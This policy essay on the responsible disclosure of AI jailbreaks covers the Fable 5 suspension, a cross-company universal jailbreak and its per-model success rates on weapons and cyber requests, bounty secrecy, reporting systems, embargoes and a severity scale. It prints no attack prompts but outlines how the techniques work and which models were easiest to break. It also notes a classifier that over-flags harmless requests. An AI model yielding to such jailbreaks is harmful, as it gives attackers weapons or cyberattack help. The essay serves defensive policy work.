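The expert support for Anthropic is also weaker than the number of signatures suggests. By Moussouris's account, she was apparently the only outside expert who had read the report, and Anthropic had chosen her. The test is also limited because it used known and planted flaws, which may be easy to find. If weaker models can find them all, Fable 5 gave an attacker nothing extra on this code, but the test doesn't show what the same technique would have unlocked on harder code.

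Anthropic's public account also changed. On 12 June, the company described the findings as a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. It did not say until 30 June that Fable 5 had written code to exploit one of them, the finding most likely to worry an official.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor. The company named the models it compared, so the government could check the claim. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified an emergency shutdown. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks some export restrictions on AI may be warranted, told CyberScoop that the administration lacked clear rules and was openly hostile to Anthropic.

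The government's conditions for bringing Fable 5 back were partly technical. Officials told WIRED that Anthropic had to address the alleged vulnerabilities, according to a FeedBagel summary. But Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a press report in which a source said an "attitude fix" might be enough.

According to the Miami Herald, Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the classifier before the government lifted the controls. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about the fix if Anthropic's figure is right and "fix" means blocking the technique, but right that the model would get worse for defenders, because the classifier also flags more harmless requests. In July she still complained that "trigger-happy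 guardrails" get in defenders' way. Anthropic didn't say how many more requests it now blocks, so outsiders can't weigh the harm to defenders against the benefit.

None of these accounts describes an attack that used Amazon's technique. Anthropic said on 12 June that it hadn't heard of any jailbreak of Fable 5 leading to a harmful result. The company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so when the order arrived it should still have had every conversation since launch and could have searched them for earlier uses of the technique. Its announcements don't include the result of any such search. The known harm came from the suspension, which took the model away from all its users, including defenders, for nearly three weeks.

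### Pliny withholds a jailbreak

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it, the opposite of his decision in June.

This gave copycats nothing to paste, which matters much more for a universal jailbreak than for a narrow one. It also kept outsiders from testing the jailbreak, so they have to rely on his reputation when judging whether it works and whether it would count as universal under any of the competing definitions. Relying on reputation is a problem even when a finder posts some evidence, as his disputed claims about Fable 5 show.

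Announcing a jailbreak while withholding the prompt tells rival jailbreakers that somebody claims to have succeeded, which may encourage them to keep trying. It also puts some pressure on the developer to look for the weakness. But unless the finder also tells the developer privately, withholding the prompt protects the public only until someone else finds an equivalent. Outsiders could not trace later misuse to a prompt they have not seen, so the absence of known harm is very weak evidence that the jailbreak caused none.

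### The UK AI Security Institute's paper

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took a more formal approach when it published a jailbreak paper in February 2026. It gave developers at least six weeks' notice and left out the attack strings and code. It also checked whether engineers could rebuild the attack from the paper.

The rebuilding check is the most useful of these precautions for other finders to copy. Leaving out a prompt protects nobody if a competent reader can recreate it in an afternoon, and a method's inventors are poor judges of how much of it they have revealed.

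The result of such a check depends on who the engineers are, how long they get and what tools they use. Someone who fails to rebuild an attack alone might succeed with a good AI agent, and agents have improved a great deal since February. The result also applies only to the paper as the engineers saw it, and if another researcher later publishes a missing piece, the two papers together may be enough to rebuild the attack.

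### A jailbreak that worked on many companies' models

The remaining case began by accident. In August 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety training programme MATS, was building a tool to generate realistic examples of AI agents misbehaving, for training monitors to catch such behaviour. On 9 September he wondered whether someone could misuse one of the tool's prompts, and within two or three hours he had turned it into a universal jailbreak. Over about the next three days he confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. If he had released the tool's code as planned, he would have published most of a working jailbreak without realising it.

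He began contacting the affected developers that month, through official channels where he could find them and informal ones where he couldn't. In October he wrote to xAI, now SpaceXAI, at the address its bounty programme lists for reporting problems with its models. He included screenshots of several very harmful answers, one with redacted evidence of clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that he received only an automated reply.

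About a year after the discovery, Barton-Cooper published his test results. He named the general kinds of technique the jailbreak combines, all of which were already public, but left out the prompt and how it combines them. Affected developers and government AI safety institutes can ask him for more detail.

By then he had tested the jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The nine most vulnerable models gave full answers to between 84% and 100% of the requests. Anthropic's newer models gave none, although the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every request. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about a third, or a quarter when it reasoned for longer. An AI judge scored the answers, and Barton-Cooper estimates that it misclassified about 1% of the successes, too few to affect the comparison.

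Some developers had therefore stopped the jailbreak, while others had released new models that were still vulnerable to it. But the developers that stopped it may not have acted on the report. Meta's newer Muse Spark 1.1, for example, blocked nearly everything, but its filters may have done so without anyone at Meta having seen the jailbreak.

SpaceXAI's response is harder to interpret. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak in autumn 2025, but when Barton-Cooper tested it again, it answered only 11% of the requests. Grok 4.5 answered one of the 179. SpaceXAI probably added safeguards to Grok 4 after releasing it, since the same model had become harder to jailbreak. The company hasn't confirmed that the report influenced this. It sent an automated reply to the email, but someone may still have read it.

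The improvement was also limited, since FAR.AI still broke Grok 4.5 easily with other combinations of techniques. SpaceXAI may have blocked this particular combination, or improved its protection enough to stop this jailbreak but not many similar ones.

There was also some evidence of rediscovery. Pliny published a jailbreak of GPT-5.2 that relied on a similar idea, and Barton-Cooper believes that neither copied the other. One similar discovery is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the companies that hadn't responded to Barton-Cooper's private warning couldn't rely on his silence to protect them.

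The potential harm was serious. An expert at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed some of Gemini's and Grok's answers about biology. Some instructions were incomplete or scientifically flawed, but the models also gave extensive, usable detail on especially dangerous topics. Barton-Cooper doesn't report anyone using the jailbreak to cause harm, but since he kept the prompt private, he would have had little chance of hearing about such misuse.

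### Reasons for publishing or staying silent

Barton-Cooper withheld the prompt because anyone could reuse it for almost any harmful request. He published the rest because he had already tried to warn the developers, the individual techniques weren't new, and he wanted the public to know that leading models were still failing. He was uneasy about the decision. Naming the weakest models may push their developers to improve them, but it also shows attackers which models to target.

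Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that other finders publish for attention, for revenge on a company that treated them badly, or to force a quick fix. A malicious finder may prefer selling a jailbreak to reporting it.

Secrecy agreements discourage private reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants can't discuss their findings without permission. Anthropic's restriction applies even to jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers publish on X instead.

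They also describe the mostly critical response on the forum Hacker News to OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. Commenters objected that the agreement participants had to sign would silence them, that they could do nothing if OpenAI rejected their submission, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report a finding. One was interested in the subject but said signing was a lot to ask. Forum comments don't show how many people capable of finding jailbreaks stay away, and those who are happy to sign have little reason to complain.

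Amazon hasn't explained its decision. Its spokesperson told Axios only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Axios found the decision puzzling because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

Finders' stated reasons for publishing may also leave out their own interests. The security firm Mindgard published a jailbreak of two Kimi models in September 2026. Its founder defended the decision by saying that Mindgard had warned the developer, Moonshot, and withheld important details from the publication, according to *Yapay zekada 'güvenlik skandalı'*, the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's account of a BBC report. Both are good reasons, but a company that tests AI security also benefits from the publicity.

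### How much notice developers need

These four cases are useful mainly as examples of what can make a disclosure succeed or fail. They are too few to establish an average effect, and they are known only because someone chose to make them public.

| Case | Time between private warning and publication | What became public | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's report on Fable 5 | Unclear | An outline, from Anthropic and Moussouris | The full report |
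| Pliny's July jailbreak | Not applicable | The claim that it exists | The jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | At least six weeks | A research paper | Attack strings and code |
| Barton-Cooper's jailbreak | About a year | Test results and the general techniques | The prompt and how it combines them |

The length of the notice seems to matter less than whether anyone at the company deals with the report. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later and published on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. That is slightly longer than the Institute's minimum of six weeks. But Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked it for comment. Moonshot then asked for more details and opened an internal review.

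This somewhat supports setting deadlines, because the prospect of bad publicity led to a reply without anyone publishing a working prompt. But the reply came too late for the copies of Kimi, an open-weight model, that people had already downloaded.

Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the export control order. Retraining a small classifier should take only hours, so Anthropic probably spent most of that time testing it and negotiating with the government. The company had a strong commercial reason to hurry, since nobody could use Fable 5 until the classifier was finished.

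Attackers can usually still use a model while its developer patches it. The suspension of Fable 5 removed that danger and most of the usual argument for an embargo. Anthropic outlined Amazon's technique in its statement on the day of the order, and Moussouris described it more fully three days later. Copycats couldn't try it on Fable 5 during the suspension, and Anthropic's new classifier was in place when the model returned.

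### How much an outline gives away

The effect of withholding the prompt differed between cases because some jailbreaks are much easier to reconstruct than others. Amazon's technique consisted largely of everyday programming requests, so a short description revealed nearly all of it. Limited disclosure would have done little to protect a model that was still online.

Barton-Cooper's outline probably reveals less, because it leaves out how to combine the techniques, and how they were combined made a large difference in FAR.AI's test. A novice can't do much with the list. A skilled attacker might still build something similar, since Barton-Cooper needed only a few hours, although he started from a prompt that already mostly worked.

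The Institute's check is a better way to answer this question than guessing. An independent finder could ask a few colleagues to run a similar check before publishing, although sharing the description with them increases the number of people who might leak it.

Publishing only a claim, as Pliny did, carries the least risk of copying but is also the least useful to everyone else. Barton-Cooper's test results at least let users and policymakers compare companies, and developers who doubt the results can ask him for the prompt.

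### What the cases encourage companies to do

Developers learned from the Fable 5 suspension that ignoring a report can be far more damaging than fixing a jailbreak. Anthropic responded by opening a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, starting a team to watch its most important reporting channels around the clock, and drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and its programme for weapons jailbreaks still requires secrecy.

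Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risks. That seems plausible, because the open programme covers the model and the kind of misuse that got Anthropic into trouble. But the company could argue that biological instructions remain dangerous after a patch, whereas a fixed cyber jailbreak is much less useful to a reader.

The same pressure may make other companies less willing to receive reports. A developer now knows that a jailbreak it considers trivial can lead to its best model being taken off the market, and that its records of a private report may become evidence that it failed to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of negligence claims could discourage developers from documenting risks at all. They suspect this may be one reason some reports go unanswered, though they don't have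 direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence.

If a company can get a rival's model shut down by showing officials a minor jailbreak, finders also have a reason to skip the developer and go straight to the government. Axios doesn't name the other companies that called the administration about Fable 5, so it isn't clear whether any of them stood to gain from its removal. One person told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

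The order did little to encourage better safeguards on less capable models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse than Fable 5 in FAR.AI's test, yet the government had Fable 5 taken offline. Officials had a reason to treat it differently, since a jailbreak of a more capable model can do more damage. But a developer whose model falls just short of Mythos could conclude that ignoring jailbreak reports carries little risk.

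## Proposed rules for reporting, embargoes and secrecy

Whether a finder can warn a company about a jailbreak, and speak about it afterwards, depends on the company and on what the jailbreak makes the model do. Some companies pay for jailbreaks but require secrecy, while others have no programme for them. Researchers have proposed common rules under which finders would tell the affected developers first and secrecy would eventually end. Any such rules are hard to apply when a developer doesn't reply or nobody can patch the model.

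### What companies accept now

OpenAI has lengthened its bounties for biological jailbreaks and raised the reward, but it still requires secrecy. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions with one jailbreak, and took applications for three weeks. The GPT-5.5 round had five questions and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme continuous and raised the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, *Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Participants still must get the company's approval and sign a secrecy agreement.

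People outside that programme have fewer options. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March but excluded jailbreaks. The bounty pays for other problems, such as hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent at least half the time.

Anthropic limits its bounty to jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers it built against universal jailbreaks. It sets payments using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers a public form for universal jailbreaks that yield information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that someone outside a bounty programme has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which isn't quite right for biology, though the form doesn't cover the other three. Anthropic takes reports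 of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the open channel it set up after the suspension.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google says this is because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they got no acknowledgement from the thumbs-down button, and Google doesn't promise to act on reports submitted through its form for illegal content. Neither tool let them explain how a jailbreak works.

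Google's reason is partly right, because making a model resist jailbreaks in general takes a long time, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's layered defences did. But blocking one reported technique can be quick. Peng and colleagues needed only one example to do this, and Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique within weeks.

Even a conversation that a user flags with the thumbs-down button could serve as that single example. But Google's staff would have to notice it among the complaints about rude or unhelpful answers, and a direct report from an expert would save them the search.

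### What secrecy protects

Companies have good reasons to want some secrecy. If a jailbreak that elicits weapons information leaks, people can use it within hours, and a patch may not stop every variant. The answers it produces stay dangerous even after a patch. A company that runs a bounty also invites strangers to produce such answers, so it needs some control over who takes part and what they do with the results.

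But these reasons don't justify everything the agreements cover. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreement covered prompts, answers, findings and communications, and the arguments for keeping each of these secret are very different:

- **Prompts** are dangerous until the patch, and often afterwards if they still work on other companies' models.
- **Answers** about weapons may never be safe to publish.
- **Findings** can be harmless. Attackers learn almost nothing from a statement that someone found a universal jailbreak in May and the company fixed it in June.
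- **Communications** show how long the company took to reply and whether it rejected a valid report. Outsiders need this information to judge the company, and it rarely helps an attacker.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar division. Confidentiality agreements would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but finders could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the jailbreak or a set period had passed. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak.

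A company could object that even a general description sometimes reveals nearly everything, as with Amazon's technique, and that it can't count on every finder to judge this well. That is a good argument for letting the company, or preferably someone independent, check an outline before publication, but not for a permanent veto.

The agreements probably don't slow patches much at the company running the bounty. A company that spends money to find jailbreaks presumably wants to fix them, even if nobody threatens to publish them. Secrecy does more harm outside the company, because customers and governments can't tell how often people break the safeguards, and other developers with the same weakness may not hear about it. The agreements also discourage some people who find jailbreaks from reporting them. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for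 the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". The $50,000 reward is reason enough for some people, but not for those who mainly want to publish.

### Protecting people who report

Testing a jailbreak usually breaks the developer's usage policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company's promise not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks if its security programme excludes them. A cautious person who finds a jailbreak may therefore decide that reporting it is riskier than staying silent or posting it under a false name.

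*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by 34 researchers in security, machine learning, law and policy. It proposes legal protection, standard reports with broad disclosure programmes to receive them, and a better way to distribute reports to everyone affected.

Longpre and Appel explain that companies' terms often ban "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and that these bans, if read broadly, could cover ordinary safety testing. They want each company to publish rules for testing and promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke those rules.

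This would help, but each promise binds only the company that makes it. Someone testing a jailbreak on models from four companies would need four promises, and a company could presumably still close the researcher's account. A company also can't permit testers to break the law, and even keeping evidence that a model produced sexual images of children may be a crime. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gave guidance on such material.

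Anonymity would also protect finders, but the proposals conflict on it. Longpre and Appel want finders to be able to report anonymously and still follow the progress of a fix. Only three of the 12 audited systems accepted anonymous reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak. Such checks would put off pseudonymous jailbreakers such as Pliny, and the benefit is small, because people who submit a jailbreak already have it. Identity checks make more sense before paying someone a bounty or showing them other people's jailbreaks.

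### Getting one report to every affected developer

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) points out that a finder who wants to warn a dozen organisations may need a day or more to fill in their forms. The audited forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used different categories for the same problems. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or planned to, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide what to fix first.

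Nine of the 12 systems provided some way to make a report public, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. Conditions for jailbreaks are worse than these counts suggest, because the Anthropic form in the audit was for security vulnerabilities and Anthropic's jailbreak bounty has much stricter terms. Companies that have a sharing process also may not use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both.

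The position paper proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive standard reports and send them to everyone who could help, including developers, hosting services, websites that distribute models and companies that build products on them. A report would explain how to reproduce the flaw and how often it occurs. Frequency matters because a model can refuse a prompt nine times and answer it the tenth, so a developer who tries it once may wrongly dismiss the report.

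FLARE-AI is a working demonstration of part of this idea. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so FLARE-AI shows people only the questions relevant to their case. A report that goes through CERT/CC would take this path:

1. The finder states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI doesn't accept reports of such material and directs the finder to the authorities.
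2. The finder completes at least six fields and at most 30. Developers particularly want the exact version and where the finder used it, because a single model can appear in many products.
3. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients. The finder chooses CERT/CC.
4. The report enters VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate fixes for software flaws. Staff there review it with a team of AI security specialists from the same institute.
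5. If they consider it warranted, they contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue a CVE number and a public notice.

The last two steps come from Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They should work well for AI vulnerabilities in software that customers run, because the notice tells customers what to update. They fit jailbreaks of hosted models less well, because outsiders often can't see when the developer changes a model, which makes a fix hard to confirm.

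FLARE-AI also isn't fully running. At its release in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers tried it on flaws they had already found, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Sending a working jailbreak to many recipients makes a leak more likely. FLARE-AI's suggested recipients can include public incident databases, so a careless submission could amount to full disclosure. Longpre and colleagues' design addresses this by giving databases only public information and developers the full details. FLARE-AI also stores no reports by default, because a central store of unpatched flaws would attract thieves. But an organisation that manages embargoes has to keep such a store, so the center proposed in the position paper would need very good security.

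### Sharing between companies

Developers have also built a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the members signed an agreement to share information about threats to their models, dangerous capabilities, and flaws such as jailbreaks. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, companies may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or testing models.

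The Forum shares working prompts with several large developers without making them public. It may also avoid a problem with bounties. It isn't clear whether a finder who has signed a secrecy agreement may warn a second company, but the company that received the report could choose to share it through the Forum.

Outsiders can't tell how well the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement works. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their models as a result, but gives no figures. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members share, which it could do without revealing any jailbreaks.

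FAR.AI's test gives a rough idea of the limits of sharing. Google has the same access to the Forum as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its model did far worse. SpaceXAI and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, aren't members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies, and it should start with those whose models are easiest to break.

### Selling early access

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, tells affected developers about flaws and sells paying customers early access to the same reports that the developers use for patching. At one point, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 published reports and 767 hidden ones, and offered "hundreds of days" of early access.

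This could protect companies that build products on somebody else's model. For instance, a bank with a customer service chatbot could block a technique itself without waiting for the developer. The sales may also help pay finders, which gives them a reason to report a jailbreak they might otherwise post online.

The closest evidence comes from the software markets that Ransbotham and colleagues studied, where private sale seemed to do no harm and may have reduced attacks. One of those markets, the Zero Day Initiative, may send its customers protection filters when it notifies the vendor, according to its *Disclosure Policy*. A filter blocks an attack without fully explaining it, whereas 0DIN advertises access to the reports themselves. The software results are therefore only partly reassuring, and the risk of misuse depends heavily on how carefully 0DIN screens its customers.

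Selling early access also gives the seller a reason to delay publication, because a report is worth less to customers once everyone can read it. Hundreds of days is much longer than a developer should need to patch a hosted model.

### When an embargo should end

Security researchers follow fairly standard deadlines for disclosing flaws in ordinary software. Google (2015) gives other vendors 90 days to patch the flaws its researchers find, plus up to 14 more if a patch is already scheduled. It judged that deadlines seemed to improve patch times, especially when enforced consistently, though it was assessing its own policy. Trail of Bits also allows 90 days under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, then waits another 30 days after the patch before publishing details.

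For a jailbreak of a hosted model, 90 days is probably too long, because the developer can block a technique in weeks. The finder and the developer could still use the extra 30 days to check that the patch stops reworded versions of the jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to manage embargoes for jailbreaks, much as CERT/CC does for software. It would accept reports all year, judge their severity by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and claim credit, and would pay them a bounty from a fund supplied by the developers. They don't specify how long the embargo should last.

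The arrangements differ in how much pressure they put on developers and what they offer a finder whose report goes unanswered.

| Arrangement | Pressure to fix | Developers it reaches | If a developer never replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounties with secrecy agreements | Little from outside | The one running the bounty, unless it shares the report | The finder still needs consent to publish |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Publication after a delay | All affected, plus hosts and product makers | The center decides when to publish |
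| FLARE-AI | None of its own | Those the finder selects, once connected | The finder can turn to CERT/CC or publish |
| Independent clearinghouse | Limited embargo and published repair times | All affected, at once | The embargo runs out |
| Frontier Model Forum | Perhaps some from other members | Members only | No public consequence |
| 0DIN | Eventual publication | Affected developers and paying customers | 0DIN can still publish |

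The clearinghouse seems the best option in theory, but nobody has built it. It would also depend on voluntary cooperation, and companies that ignore reports now are the least likely to join. It could still write to those companies and say publicly if they don't answer.

Publishing repair times for each model would pressure developers without giving attackers a prompt. But a company could report a quick repair after blocking only the original wording, so the clearinghouse should count a jailbreak as repaired only when new variations fail too. Counting jailbreaks per model would be worse than timing repairs, because a company that welcomes reports would appear less secure than one that discourages them.

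The clearinghouse could also record how often separate finders submit the same jailbreak, which would supply the missing rediscovery rate. If several people found the same jailbreak within a month, that would be a strong reason to shorten embargoes.

### When nobody replies or no patch is possible

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), the security firm modzero immediately publishes information about a software flaw if the vendor ignores several attempts at contact over 14 days.

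Publishing the prompt for a universal jailbreak could be the worst choice in this situation, because it would attract copycats to a model whose developer has just shown it may not be paying attention. In the earlier example, carrying out a threat against a slow developer led to about three times as much misuse as staying silent.

A finder can increase the pressure in steps without publishing the prompt:

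1. After about two weeks without a reply, send the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a government AI safety institute and any other affected developer.
2. When the embargo ends, publish the date of the report, the affected models and the company's failure to respond.
3. Add a general description of the technique only if people who have not seen the prompt can't rebuild it from the description.

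Moonshot's case suggests this could work, since the company contacted Mindgard after the BBC asked for comment. But naming a vulnerable model also shows attackers where to look, so the finder should try the private steps first. If attackers are already using the jailbreak widely, secrecy protects fewer people, so there is a better case for publishing more, sooner.

An embargo on a jailbreak that affects several companies shouldn't end as soon as the quickest company has a patch, but it also can't be extended indefinitely for the slowest. In a hypothetical case, five of six developers fix a jailbreak within three weeks and the sixth never answers. Publishing the prompt on day 45 would endanger people mainly through the sixth company's model. Publishing only the test results would show that the other five could fix the jailbreak, which would embarrass the sixth without helping attackers much.

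An open-weight model may never be patched. The Disclosure Coordination Center's long list of recipients would be useful because a hosting service can put a safety classifier in front of the model even if the developer can't recall the copies, though people who run the model on their own machines can avoid it. An embargo for such a model should therefore have a fixed end date that doesn't depend on a patch. After that date, the finder can warn the public that the safeguards don't work, but still has little reason to publish a prompt that mostly helps people who couldn't remove the safeguards themselves.

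### What the law requires

Governments have started to build reporting systems, but mostly for software flaws and harmful incidents. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse. Carnegie Mellon University describes recent federal plans for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" as part of an effort to coordinate how people find, confirm and fix AI vulnerabilities. It expects FLARE-AI and CERT/CC to feed reports into such a system. The purpose Carnegie Mellon describes covers a flaw like the one in Langflow much more clearly than a jailbreak that yields instructions for a chemical weapon. A government clearinghouse could reach every affected developer, but finders may hesitate to use it after the Fable 5 suspension, when a report to officials led to a shutdown within a day.

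The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that sell software and connected devices to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to notify the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, according to the disclosure policy of the security research group 1seal. A fuller notice must follow within 72 hours.

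It isn't clear whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw. Even if it does, a company that hears of one privately from a researcher wouldn't have to report it unless the company also knew of attacks. A company that doesn't search its logs for earlier uses of the jailbreak may never learn of those attacks. The duty could therefore discourage the searches that would best show how much misuse a jailbreak has caused.

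Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act provides for incident reports about high-risk AI systems. This duty concerns harm that has happened, so it probably doesn't cover a jailbreak that a researcher has found but nobody has used. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for the EU's AI Office or other regulators, although some of the organisations that receive its reports can forward them.

The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping legal reporting duties narrow. It warns that companies share less if telling a competitor about a jailbreak might trigger a report to a regulator, a penalty or a lawsuit, and that broad duties could bury serious incidents under trivial ones. The flood of reports to open-source maintainers makes the second worry credible. But the Forum represents the companies that would have to report, and it wants to leave near-misses and less serious problems to voluntary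 channels, so the public would not see most of the jailbreaks that researchers find.

Requiring developers to publish totals would avoid most of these objections. Each developer could state how many valid jailbreak reports it received in a year and how long it took to reply and to fix the flaws. Regulators would receive one document instead of thousands of alerts, and no company would have to reveal a working prompt or what a competitor had told it.

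Fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a US state bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to their most advanced models, but backed away after public criticism. Such a law might make companies less afraid to keep records of jailbreaks, but it would also weaken their reasons to fix them. A narrower law could give developers a legal reason to read reports by protecting those that act on a report within a set time and leaving those that ignore it fully liable.

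## Severity ratings and limits on what is published

A severity rating helps a developer decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and could also help a finder decide how much to publish. When Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June 2026 about the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 suspension, they had no common scale for rating severity. Two draft scales followed within five months, both similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

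### How Anthropic's draft adds up

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

- Capability gain is measured against existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up. If much of the output is wrong, the score falls, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful parts.
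- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, assuming they already know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Without this rule, a jailbreak that produced only textbook material could get full marks on the other three axes and look dangerous. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A database attack found in ordinary tutorials gets CJS-0, and a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks gets CJS-4.

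The total sets a minimum level. Graders can raise it if, for instance, the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon or the jailbreak has already exposed one very dangerous flaw.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell as an example of a capability gain that disappeared. In December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find only this software flaw would have had a high capability gain. Its breadth score of zero would have held down the total, but a grader could still have raised the level because Log4Shell was a new critical flaw in very widely used software. Today the capability gain would be zero, so the grader would stop at CJS-0, even if the prompt were public and anyone could use it.

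The danger can also rise over time, though in this example it only falls. A technique that adds nothing today may also work on a stronger later model, where it could unlock much more. A finder who publishes the technique because it is rated CJS-0 can't take it back when the new model comes out.

The draft also gives little weight to how much a jailbreak helps novices, because the capability gain score depends on whether the output is useful to experts. That test makes sense for finding new vulnerabilities, but most copycats lack expertise. A jailbreak that let thousands of them run ordinary ransomware could do a great deal of harm even if experts learned nothing new from it.

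### One jailbreak scored twice

The discoverability score depends partly on whether the finder makes the technique public. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The table shows a hypothetical jailbreak's scores in both cases, using invented numbers and assuming that the full discoverability score is 2.

| | Kept confidential | Made public |
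|---|---:|---:|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

If "High" began at 6 points, publication alone would move this jailbreak from Medium to High, even though the model's behavior would not have changed. That is reasonable as an estimate of risk, because more people could now use the jailbreak.

Rating jailbreaks as more severe once they are public becomes a problem if the rating determines how fast the developer responds. Suppose a company fixes High jailbreaks within days and leaves Medium ones for months. A finder whose private report is waiting could speed up the fix by posting the prompt. The company could also keep its ratings low by requiring secrecy from everyone who reports to it. Anthropic's draft doesn't set such deadlines, but companies want severity scales largely to set priorities.

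A zero for confidentiality is also too generous, because it ignores the chance that someone else could find the same technique. Under the draft's rules, a technique that is very easy to find gets the full score because it might as well be public, while a confidential one gets zero. These rules conflict when a jailbreak is both easy to find and confidential, and the full score is the sensible choice in that case.

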